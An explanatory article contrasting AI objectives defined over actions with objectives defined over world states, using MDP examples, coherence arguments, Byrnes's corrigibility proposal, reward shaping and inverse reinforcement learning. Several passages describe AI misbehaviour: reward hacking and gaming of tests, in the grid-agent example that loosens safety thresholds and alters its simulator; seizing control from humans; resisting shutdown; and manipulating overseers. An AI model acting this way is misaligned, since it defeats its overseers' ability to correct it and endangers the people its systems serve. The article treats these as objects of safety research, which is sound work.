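# Defining AI Objectives over Actions or over States of the World

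## What does it mean to define an AI's objective over actions or over states?

An AI system's objective is the standard for judging which of its possible behaviours are better. Designers use objectives to train a system and to direct it once it is running. An action-centred objective scores what the system does, regardless of the consequences. For an office assistant, "ask before deleting a file" is an objective of this kind. A state-centred objective, such as "every file is still there at the end of the day", scores the state of the world, however it came about.

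The designer must also decide how the system uses the score. The system can maximise the score, aim for a fixed value and stop there, or keep it within a range. People often conflate this decision with the choice between evaluating actions and evaluating states, partly because the agent in the standard mathematical framework maximises whatever its objective evaluates.

### The Markov decision process

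That framework is the Markov decision process, in which an agent makes choices step by step in an environment, meaning everything outside the agent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, lists five elements of the process: states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor.

In a greenhouse, for example, a computer might set the vents, heater and watering valves once an hour. A state describes the greenhouse at one moment: the air temperature, soil moisture, hour of the day and size of the tomato plants. An action is a setting of the vents, heater and valves. The transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a sunny morning with the vents shut, air at 24 °C might have a 70 per cent chance of reaching 26 °C an hour later. The reward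 function assigns a number to each step, and the discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions over time.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Anything from the past that still matters must therefore be part of the state. If a brick wall that soaked up yesterday's sun warms the air tonight, the state must include the wall's temperature. The framework also assumes that the agent observes the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the same field, treats this as a special case of a broader model in which the agent may see only part of the state. The broader model is a better fit for a real greenhouse with three thermometers. According to the same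 overview, control engineers speak of a "controller" instead of an agent, "costs" instead of rewards and a "plant" instead of an environment.

The agent's overall score is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the coming step, r₂ is the reward for the step after it, and γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in the coming hour counts in full, the same reward an hour later counts 0.9, and ten hours later it counts about 0.35. Even a reward of 1 every hour for ever adds up to a finite sum, 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. For every reward function, the standard task is to find the policy that maximises expected return, which is the average return under the probabilities in P.

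### Three forms of reward

A reward function can depend on different parts of each step. R(s) depends only on the state, so it could give 1 for every hour in which the soil is moist enough and 0 otherwise. R(s, a) depends on the state and the action taken in it, so it could give 1 each time the controller opens the vents while the air is above 25 °C. R(s, a, s′) also depends on the state in which the step ends. It could give the weight the crop gained during the hour, minus a penalty for the gas the heater burned. Without discounting, the hourly weight gains add up to the gain for the whole season, because each hour starts at the weight where the last one ended.

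It would be tidy if R(s) always meant a state-centred objective and R(s, a) an action-centred one. The second half of that does not hold. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward over the whole step and then calls this form interchangeable with R(s, a). The reason is that one can average over the possible next states:

R(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 if the air is below 25 °C an hour from now. At 27 °C, opening the vents achieves this with probability 0.8, and leaving them shut with probability 0.1. The designer can then write R(27 °C, open) = 0.8 and R(27 °C, shut) = 0.1, and an agent that maximises expected return will make the same choices as before. The formula now mentions an action and no future state, but the 0.8 still reflects how likely opening the vents is to cool the air enough. If the vent motor seizes, the correct value drops,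 whereas a reward of 1 for giving the command to open would stay at 1. Finding out what an objective evaluates therefore requires asking what would change the score, because the notation alone doesn't show it.

### Four instructions for one greenhouse

Consider four instructions that a grower might want the controller to follow.

The instruction "Open the vents above 25 °C" is action-centred, and the temperature is only the trigger. If the vent motor seizes, the controller still sends the command every time the air passes 25 °C, so it follows its instruction perfectly even as the greenhouse heats up to 38 °C. The grower presumably chose the rule to keep the greenhouse cool, but the controller's score doesn't depend on whether it stays cool.

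"22 °C at noon" is an achievement goal, which *Initial States and Goals*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines as a proposition that must be true in the final state. The goal is met even if clouds bring the air to 22 °C at noon without the controller's help, or if the house nearly froze at dawn. The controller has nothing left to do after noon.

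"Soil moisture always between 30 and 40 per cent" is a maintenance goal, which the same textbook defines as a proposition that must be true in every state the agent passes through. It adds that maintenance goals are often safety goals, which are about staying away from bad states. One dry hour violates the goal, and later watering cannot undo that. The goal is also never completed, so a controller that has kept the soil moist for a month must still keep it moist for the next hour.

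The textbook gives these definitions for a fully observable, deterministic world, where a plan either makes a proposition true or does not. Weather is unpredictable, so no controller can guarantee "always". A grower who wants that has to decide how rare a failure must be, or how bad one failure is compared with another. The goal alone specifies neither, since soil at 29 per cent fails it just as soil at 5 per cent does.

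"As much crop as possible" is an outcome to be maximised, so there is no weight of crop at which the controller could stop. "Outcome" can mean a final state or a whole course of events. Here it means a final state, the crop on the day of harvest.

The four instructions differ in what is evaluated and in how the controller should use the evaluation. Combining these two distinctions gives a table with six cells, and two more instructions fill the cells that the first four leave empty.

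| What the objective evaluates | Maximise | Reach a target | Stay within a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Match the head grower's choices as often as possible | Water every bed once before dusk | Open the vents above 25 °C |
| States | As much crop as possible | 22 °C at noon | Soil moisture always between 30 and 40 per cent |

The vent rule belongs in the last column because it defines a set of permitted actions for every hour. Above 25 °C it permits only one vent position, and below that it permits any position. The controller complies by always choosing a permitted position.

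The crop and moisture instructions belong in the same row because both concern the condition of the greenhouse, regardless of how the controller achieves it. But only the crop instruction always leaves the controller more to do. Another kilogram might come from more heat, from running the lamps all night, or from planting over the path the grower uses to reach the door. A state-centred objective may therefore be maximised or not. The same is true of an action-centred one: a controller trained to copy the head grower as closely as possible is maximising the match between its actions and the grower's. A designer who replaces a rule about actions with a description of a desired state still has to decide whether the controller should maximise.

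The table's columns are less distinct than they look. If an engineer puts the moisture range into a Markov decision process as a reward of 1 for every hour in range, the standard agent still maximises, but it maximises time in range rather than moisture. With γ = 0.9, a policy that holds the range for ever earns 10, and a policy that holds it for five hours and then loses it for good earns about 4.1. A perfect policy can reach the maximum score of 10, whereas an objective of growing as much crop as possible has no maximum. Even so, the agent can keep working to make a lapse less likely.

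Some agents are guided by a description of a state without ranking all the alternatives. *On Goal-Models*, an online essay, gives the example of an architect designing a cathedral, who has a sense of the ideal building and how its parts fit together. The architect might find it very hard to give a meaningful score to how far another cathedral falls short, or to choose between a chance of one and a different chance of another. Instead, the architect keeps moving in whatever direction seems to lead closer to the ideal. Similarly, a rocket fixed on its target doesn't calculate how bad it would be to miss to the left or to the right. Agents like these are not necessarily moderate. The essay counts an unwillingness to compromise among the things that make artists and architects great.

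### What an agent pursues and what trained it

So far the instructions have gone straight into the controller, but most current AI systems acquire their behaviour by training, and for them the word "goal" can refer to two different things. *Two Notions of a Goal*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, separates target states from success metrics. Target states are the conditions an agent's actions are directed at. A success metric is the quantity that distinguishes better from worse, such as the reward in reinforcement learning. "Success" here means success from the agent's own perspective, according to the author's reply to a reader, not from the perspective of the people trying to align it with their wishes.

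Suppose engineers train the greenhouse controller in a simulator, with crop weight as the reward. Over thousands of simulated summers, it learns to hold the air at 24 °C and keep the soil damp, because these conditions produce heavy crops in summer. Crop weight is the success metric, and warm air over damp soil is the target state. The engineers then end the training, so the reward is no longer computed, and install the controller. In its first winter, it still holds the air at 24 °C, burning gas day and night even though the light is too weak for the plants to use the warmth.

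Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, survey what researchers mean by "AI alignment". Some of these researchers worry about systems that bring about a target state of affairs in the real world, whether or not anybody intended or specified that goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that developers often train a system by reinforcement learning, stop early and deploy it with its parameters frozen. Such a system does not explicitly optimise a state-centred objective once it is in use, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it did. The reward function can therefore be state-centred when the finished system is not, or the reverse. For example, a controller trained purely to copy a grower's actions could, in principle, end up steering towards the conditions that the grower used to keep.

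Even the reward is usually only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Crop weight, for example, is a fairly good proxy for a good harvest under ordinary growing methods, but a controller may discover that heavy watering before picking produces heavy, tasteless tomatoes. Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so far that the thing it stood for gets worse. Goodhart's law, a saying that began in economics, states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers use the term reward hacking when an AI system scores highly on its stated objective in a way that its designer did not intend. Marklund and colleagues imagine a highly capable coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid, with a reward based on the number of outages and on passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, which happen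 when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. It scores well on both measures while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. They also point out that most reward hacking in the earlier literature was benign, and that a designer can typically patch any one failure after finding it.

### Consequentialist and deontological objectives

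"Action-centred" and "state-centred" are not standard terms. Researchers who build software agents make a similar distinction between "procedural" and "declarative" goals, or more plainly "goals-to-do" and "goals-to-be". In work on AI risk, the closest established terms come from moral philosophy, where conduct is judged by its results under consequentialist theories and by duties and rules under deontological ones.

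Marklund and colleagues call an AI's objective consequentialist if it evaluates the agent by outcomes, and deontological if it evaluates the agent's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what people did. Formally, a consequentialist reward function takes an outcome and returns a number. Actions are not an input, so two policies that lead to the same outcome earn the same reward.

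Their definition of "outcome" covers more than the state at one moment. In the coding agent example, an outcome is a whole trajectory of future observations: the requests that come in, the data, and the logs from testing and use. By this definition, the moisture goal is as consequentialist as the crop goal, since a season of moisture readings is an outcome. The drawback of such a broad definition is that a consequentialist reward can depend on something very close to the controller's actions if the observations include a log of when the vents opened.

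The paper defines "consequentialist" without mentioning maximising. It separately assumes that the agent selects the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, and its theorems on catastrophe depend on both the definition and this assumption. The paper later keeps the reward consequentialist but weakens the agent. A parameter for optimisation pressure sets how strongly the agent pursues reward relative to its tendency towards policies chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. This agent still prefers more reward to less but does not fully maximise it, and it fits none of the table's three columns very well.

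## Can an objective of one kind be rewritten as the other?

Often it can, but usually only if the designer also changes what the state records.

### A borrowed drill

Suppose a workshop robot needs a drill that belongs to a person at the next bench. The robot can ask for the drill or take it without asking. The engineers define the state only by whether the robot is holding the drill, and give a reward of 1 if it is holding the drill at the end. The reward is the same whether the robot asked for the drill or just took it. If the owner refuses one request in ten, asking earns 0.9 on average and taking earns 1, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the drill.

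The engineers could add a rule about actions, such as a penalty of 2 for taking the drill without asking. Or they could add a second fact to the state, "permission was given", and give the reward only when the robot holds the drill with permission. Taking the drill without asking then earns 0, and asking still earns 0.9. This objective scores only the final state of the world, yet it makes the robot ask, just as the penalty does.

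If the new fact becomes true whenever the owner agrees, the robot can take the drill first and get consent afterwards, so the state also has to record which came first. At the extreme, the state records everything that has happened so far, and any rule about conduct becomes a condition on the final state, such as "the record contains no taking without prior consent".

The drawback is the number of possible records. If a greenhouse controller opens or shuts the vents once an hour, there are 2²⁴ possible records of a single day's commands, or almost 17 million. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) doubt in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that it is reasonable for an agent to learn from rewards based on a general history.

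Engineers can also turn a state-centred objective into a rule about actions by working out which action leads to the best result in each state and instructing the robot to take it. The rule fits only the environment they worked it out for. If the owner moves the drill from its hook to a cupboard, a robot with the original objective has a reason to look for it there, while a robot with the rule keeps reaching for the empty hook.

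### Circular preferences

The choice of state description also matters in a long-running argument about how capable AI systems will behave. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that agents with inconsistent preferences waste things they value. He imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The diner then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, both for free, and ends up with the original slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy, such as keeping the first slice, does strictly better. Any consistent ranking of the toppings would prevent the loss, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one ranking over another.

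The same reasoning applies to quantities. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, which is three fewer apples than if she had not traded. Yudkowsky adds similar examples involving chance and concludes that if an agent never visibly wastes what it wants, observers can treat it as maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the values the agent places on outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

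These examples depend on assumptions about what the agent wants. Yudkowsky notes that the pizza case assumes the diner prefers more money to less. He also allows that a person might pay extra because they value feeling certain during the minute before a coin is tossed, though he thinks this is a poor reason when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues more generally that the conclusions of such "money-pump" arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that could be false. Yudkowsky, too, presents his examples as informal illustrations of the mathematics.

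Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that a utility function over whole histories can fit any behaviour at all. Take any policy π that prescribes one action after each history h, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets the highest possible total over a fixed number of steps. A robot that spends all day picking up the drill and putting it down is therefore maximising a utility function of this kind. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez extends the point to every object in the universe, since each perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to all others. Fernandez accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Still, knowing only that an agent maximises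 some function over histories rules out no behaviour. Predicting what the agent will do requires some restriction on the function, such as a limit on what it depends on or how complicated it can be.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, uses a version of the pizza story in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) to show what Yudkowsky and Shah each assume. A restaurant customer keeps paying a penny to exchange one pizza for another, returning to pizzas they have already given up. The customer is wasting money if they care about which pizza they end up with. But they may have no interest in pizza and simply enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, in which case they are buying cheap entertainment and satisfying their own preferences skilfully. Yudkowsky's verdict holds only if the customer's preferences are about the final pizza, whereas Shah's construction allows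 preferences about anything, including the waiter's trips.

The circle disappears if the state also includes the number of trips the waiter has made, because the customer then never returns to an earlier state and every swap leads to a state the customer prefers. Whether the behaviour is circular therefore depends on which facts the state includes.

### "The humans will remain in control"

Byrnes asks whether an AI can be corrigible, in the narrow sense that it doesn't try to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals, and doesn't push them towards using the switch. He distinguishes preferences about future states from all others. An agent with preferences about future states compares two courses of action by the state of the world after they are finished, typically long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens while the actions are being carried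 out.

Byrnes claims that nobody can reduce "the humans will remain in control" to a ranking of later states. The closest ranking would favour states in which humans end up in control. An AI could reach such a state by taking power from people now and giving it back much later.

One commenter disagreed, arguing that this is plainly a preference for humans to be in control at every future moment. That would make it a maintenance goal, like the one for soil moisture, and the final state alone cannot show whether the AI met it. Byrnes's claim therefore holds in a narrower form. A ranking of the states after a plan ends cannot express continuous human control unless those states include a reliable record of who was in control during the plan.

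Another commenter argued that control depends on what would happen if people wanted to switch the AI off. If nobody ever presses the switch, a log of presses and shutdowns will look the same for an AI that would have stopped and one that would have carried on, so adding the log to the state does not show whether the AI would have stopped. The commenter also warned that an AI with preferences about whether people press the switch has an incentive to manipulate them.

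Byrnes proposes an AI that scores its plans on both kinds of concept. His deliberately simple example is an AI that makes paperclips. It assesses how well each plan matches the concept "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and how well it matches "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the two assessments, perhaps as a weighted average, and chooses a plan that does well on both.

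Suppose one plan scores 0.9 for making paperclips and 0.1 for keeping people in control, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the first plan gets 0.5 and the second 0.75, so the AI chooses the second and leaves people in control. If paperclips get 90% of the weight, the first gets 0.82 and the second 0.63, so the AI chooses the first and takes control away. One commenter asked how Byrnes would combine the scores, and whether a weight on control large enough to keep the AI safe would also make the AI useless.

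Byrnes says it is an open question how an AI would learn these concepts and what would happen in strange situations where they break down. He also considers whether the AI might rewrite itself to stop caring about human control. He argues that the AI would reject such a plan because it would score very badly on control, but he concedes that this argument does not cover accidental changes the AI makes to itself.

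Byrnes's essay links the difficulty of earlier work on corrigibility to a search for utility functions over future states. A reader pointed out that three earlier papers were not restricted to such functions. One defined reward on histories, another defined utility over a first action, an observation and a second action, and the third gave a reward at every time step. Byrnes admitted that he had not read the first. Since researchers had already tried objectives that include history, a restriction to future states cannot alone explain why they found no full solution.

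The commenter who asked about weights also found the proposal too abstract. They wanted Byrnes to build a small toy environment and write "the humans remain in control" as a mathematical function. They noted that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, had tried more concrete approaches without success. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to formalise such concepts, but people use them all the time. "Going to the football game", for instance, combines actions, expectations about what will happen on the way and expectations about the result. He said he had meant to rebut the claim that this line of research was doomed, not to present a working plan. He had also become somewhat more sceptical of the approach. The football example shows that a mind can plan with concepts that nobody has written as formulas, but not that such a concept would remain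 reliable when a powerful planner searches for plans that score highly on it.

### The dispute over capable agents

Byrnes expects powerful AI systems to have preferences about the distant future and, like Yudkowsky, criticises people who think developers can avoid this entirely. The two disagree about whether these will be the systems' only preferences. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), an essay on why AI alignment is technically hard, Byrnes names "consequentialist preferences" as one of three apparent reasons he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. A commenter on the essay objected that Yudkowsky never says he expects all of a superintelligent AI's preferences to be about future outcomes, and that Yudkowsky might accept a mixture.

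The commenter who asked for a mathematical version of Byrnes's proposal made the related point that Yudkowsky thinks of preferences as ranking whole worlds, including how they unfold. On this view, an agent could want diamonds while the stars last and paperclips afterwards. Byrnes replied that caring about several future dates still counts as caring about future states, as long as what happens during the plan has little influence on the decision. He added that one of Yudkowsky's essays on AI systems that defer to humans would be trivially false without the assumption that preferences concern only the future.

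Some of the dispute is therefore over what "future states" includes, but there is also a substantive disagreement about whether a mixture of preferences would last. According to what Byrnes calls the internal competition argument, an AI that starts with mixed preferences will end up with purely consequentialist ones as it reflects on itself. The commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* found this the closest to an argument they believed. The drill robot shows how this might happen. Its preference for having the drill tomorrow gives it a reason to remove any scruple that might stand in the way, while a scruple about its present act gives it no reason to keep that scruple tomorrow. Byrnes's requirement that humans remain in control is less vulnerable to being removed this way, because it applies to the entire plan, including any plan to rewrite the AI.

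Yudkowsky returned to Shah's objection in 2026. He argued that reinforcement learning with rewards based on later outcomes would penalise strategies that go round in circles, so training would eliminate a preference for circular histories even though such a preference is logically possible. One respondent agreed that this is a good reason to expect AI systems to pursue outcomes. But it is a prediction about how developers will train them, and coherence arguments alone do not establish it.

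The participants also discussed a pretend stock market in a school, where the pupils don't care about ending up with play money and only want prices to match their favourite funny numbers. Nobody would bother to take the many easy profits available. Another participant answered that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to people who behave consistently. How far this applies to AI depends on what developers reward. Grading an AI system only on the results of long tasks puts similar pressure on it, which developers could reduce by also grading how it does the work.

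### A task that no reward on single steps can express

Shah starts with behaviour and constructs a utility function to fit it. Abel and colleagues ask what happens if the designer knows what behaviour she wants but can use only an ordinary reward function. In their thought experiment, Alice has a task in mind and tries to convey it to Bob, an agent that maximises reward.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. A partial ordering ranks some items against each other and may leave others unranked. The reward covers one step at a time and cannot depend on earlier history. In the standard version, a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one.

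Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three definitions of a task includes tasks that no reward on single steps can express. One example is "always move the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's position. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down, and no such reward can make all four better than every other policy.

A smaller case shows the reason. Suppose a robot alternates between rooms A and B, whatever it does, and leaves each room through either the left or the right door. It should always use the left doors or always use the right ones. Let a_L and a_R be the rewards for the two doors in room A, and b_L and b_R the rewards in room B. A robot that starts in A, uses door x there and uses door y in B has the return

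V(x, y) = (a_x + γb_y) / (1 − γ²)

because the same two rewards repeat every two steps. It follows that

V(L, L) + V(R, R) = V(L, R) + V(R, L)

since both sides contain the same four rewards. If each consistent policy beat each mixed one, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. Abel and colleagues also give the reverse of this case, in which the agent must choose a different action in each of two states, and the same arithmetic rules it out.

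The state "the robot is in room B" doesn't record which door the robot used in room A. If the engineers add the last door used to the state, they can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot uses the same door again. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the result of Abel and colleagues in the same way, as a limit on rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space.

Designers can also change the form of the objective. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that two alternatives can express the task of choosing a different action in each state, which an ordinary reward cannot. One is a reward machine, which gives the reward function a small memory. The other is linear temporal logic, a language for conditions on whole trajectories, such as "the robot eventually reaches A". However, ordinary rewards can express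 some policy orderings that linear temporal logic cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) still rewards single steps but uses several numbers instead of one, and shows that every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some reward of this form.

To see how often rewards fail to express a task, Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets in such small environments are a poor guide to how often this happens with tasks people want. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It needs a description of the environment, which matters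 because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

### What remains when the state description is fixed

If designers can add anything to the state, "never take the drill without asking" and "no unpermitted taking has occurred" differ mostly in notation. Once they fix the state description, they can test for a real difference by comparing two histories that end in the same recorded state. An objective that scores only the final state must score both histories the same. A maintenance goal can score them differently if they passed through different states, and a reward for actions can do so if the robot acted differently. The door task needs more than either, because it depends on how actions at different times relate to each other.

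Adding facts to the state also changes what the system has to observe. The robot that needs permission must be able to find out whether the owner agreed, and if it relies on a log, it will treat a false entry as consent. The drill's position is much easier to check than how the robot got it. "The robot has the drill" and "the owner lent the robot the drill" both describe states, but a robot can satisfy the first by stealing the drill. A designer who wants a system to bring about and keep a desired state must therefore decide which parts of the history to include in the description.

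## Why would describing a desired state prevent mechanical over-optimisation?

Over-optimisation is mechanical when an agent keeps raising its score after this has stopped doing any good. There are four separate reasons to expect less of it from an agent whose objective describes a desired state than from one that earns points for its actions. Three concern what the objective evaluates, and the last concerns maximising itself.

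### Points for cleaning

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give the best-known reason in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. A designer might score a robot vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A robot that maximises this score cleans the floor, dumps the dirt back on it and cleans it again.

Suppose the floor has five squares, all dirty, and the robot has 100 steps. In each step it can clean one square or dump dirt on one square, and it earns one point per cleaning. If it cleans the floor and stops, it earns 5 points. If it then alternates between dumping and cleaning for the remaining 95 steps, it fits in 47 more cleanings and earns 52 points in total. If it can dump dirt on all five squares in one step, as in the textbook's version, it earns 84.

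Russell and Norvig suggest scoring the floor instead, with one point for each clean square at each step. The robot that cleans and stops now earns 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 points while it works and 5 points in each of the other 95 steps, for a total of 490. The robot that alternates between dumping and cleaning has only four clean squares each time it dumps dirt, so it earns 442.

| What the robot does | One point per cleaning | One point per clean square per step |
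|---|---|---|
| Cleans the floor and stops | 5 | 490 |
| Keeps dirtying and cleaning one square | 52 | 442 |
| Keeps dirtying and cleaning all five | 84 | 250 |

The textbook's general rule is to base the score on what one wants in the environment rather than on how one thinks the agent should behave. Course slides from Drake University still present the two ways of scoring side by side.

The example counts against one kind of action-centred objective, which rewards the robot every time it cleans, even if it dumped the dirt itself. "Clean any dirty square you find, and never dump dirt" is also an action-centred objective, but it leaves the robot nothing to gain from dumping. Subtracting a point for each dumping works too. The robot that alternates between cleaning and dumping then scores 52 − 48 = 4, one point less than the robot that stops after five cleanings.

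Scoring how clean the floor is can also be harder than weighing the dirt collected. The first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) notes this difficulty in a footnote about an agent that brings in a load of dirt each morning in order to clean it up. Designers may count actions simply because actions are easy to count. If they score the floor through the robot's own sensors, they also have to worry about tampering.

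Adding up clean squares also doesn't settle which condition of the floor is best. A robot that keeps four squares clean for 100 steps scores 400. So does a robot that keeps all five clean for 80 steps and leaves all five dirty for 20. The textbook leaves the reader to decide which is preferable. Only the first robot would meet a maintenance goal of at least four clean squares at every step.

### Bonuses for progress

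If the robot gains a point each time it cleans a square and loses one each time it dumps dirt on a clean square, its total reward is the change in the number of clean squares. This is a special case of a general method for rewarding progress towards a state.

A reward that arrives only at the goal gives an untrained agent little to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) describes an agent that had to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

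*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces such failures to the form of the bonus. Klassen (2016), in a lecture of the same name about the paper, illustrates the problem with a short path. The agent loses 1 point for each move, gains 100 for reaching the goal, and gains a bonus of 3 for each move towards it. One move forward and one move back therefore earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one that goes straight to the goal.

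The remedy is to assign every state a number, its potential Φ(s), and give the agent a bonus equal to the change in potential when it moves. On Klassen's path the potentials rise from 0 to 3, 6 and 9. A move forward earns a bonus of 3 and a move back loses 3, so the agent loses 2 points on a round trip, as it would without bonuses.

With a discount factor γ, the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

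F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, sₙ the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because the term for each state between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as the trajectory gets longer. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. The bonuses therefore change the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy remains the same. Without discounting, the same argument works if every trajectory ends in the same final state.

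Leaving γ out of the formula would again give the agent a reason to ride in circles. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the designer rewards the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Moving from potential 0 to potential 3 adds 3, and moving back one step later subtracts 3, which is discounted to 2.7. The agent therefore gains 0.3 on each round trip. Under the correct formula, the move forward adds 2.7 and the move back subtracts a discounted 2.7, so the two cancel.

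*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, a bonus that lacks the potential form may lead to worse policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this work by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

A potential can reward only progress that the state records. Klassen describes a grid on which the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state includes the flags collected so far, so the potential can rise each time the agent collects one.

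Potential-based bonuses don't change which behaviour is optimal, whether the original objective is good or bad. If the original reward is a point per cleaning, a robot with these bonuses still does best by dumping dirt and cleaning it up. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these bonuses learns in the same way as an agent without them whose initial estimates of each action's value include the potentials. The potentials therefore guide what the agent tries first. Going in circles earns no net bonus, but the agent still maximises the original reward as hard as before.

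### Goals that survive a change of means

Shaping makes it harder to infer an objective from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain an expert's demonstrations of a task. Potential-based bonuses do not change the best behaviour, so researchers cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the expert's reward contained any.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) explains why rewarding actions can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the route to a goal goes left around a wall. An algorithm that learns rewards from an expert's behaviour may infer a reward for turning left, because turning left took the expert to a more promising state. If someone then moves the wall so that the only route goes right, the agent still earns a reward for turning left.

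They solve this by allowing only rewards of the form R(s), which cannot reward a turn itself. They prove that this works if the expert's true reward depends only on the state and the environment's states are sufficiently connected. A state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour then equals the true one up to a constant, so optimising it produces the right behaviour however the environment's transition probabilities change. They also prove that, in this case, a reward that stays correct under every such change must be state-only.

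The method trains a neural network to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to make its steps look like the expert's. The network's score contains a reward for the current state and a separate shaping term, which can absorb any bonuses. In a small test with 16 states and 4 actions, the method recovered the true reward when the learned reward could depend only on the state. When it could also depend on actions, the learned reward had shaping mixed in.

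Fu and colleagues then tried two harder tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a target in a maze, where the way around the wall was on the left during training and on the right during the test. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and they then disabled and shrank its two front legs. For both tasks, they inferred a reward in the original environment and used it to train a new agent in the changed one. For comparison, they also trained an agent on the true reward and transferred a policy that imitated the expert. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

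| What guided the agent | Maze with a moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Inferred reward, states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Inferred reward, states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Imitated policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, agents trained on the state-only reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one. Agents trained on rewards for states and actions headed for the old route, which was now blocked. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn its body and crawl on its hind legs, a gait the expert had never shown. The alternatives did not get the ant to move forwards at all.

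The ant still earned only about 41 per cent of what it earned with the true reward. Restricting rewards to states was not enough by itself, since an earlier method with the same restriction scored −41.8 in the maze and −43.4 with the ant. The restriction can also lower performance when nothing changes. On a standard running task with a simulated "half-cheetah", the state-only version scored 892, against 1,840 for the version that could also reward actions.

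Later studies found poor transfer with the method in some settings, and researchers disagree about why. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes theoretical cases that satisfy the connectedness condition of Fu and colleagues and in which the method still fails to recover the reward. It proposes a different condition:

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

Here P is the matrix of probabilities that the expert moves from each state to each other state, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The condition fails, for example, if the states form two groups with no path between them. The demonstrations then cannot show how rewards in one group compare with rewards in the other.

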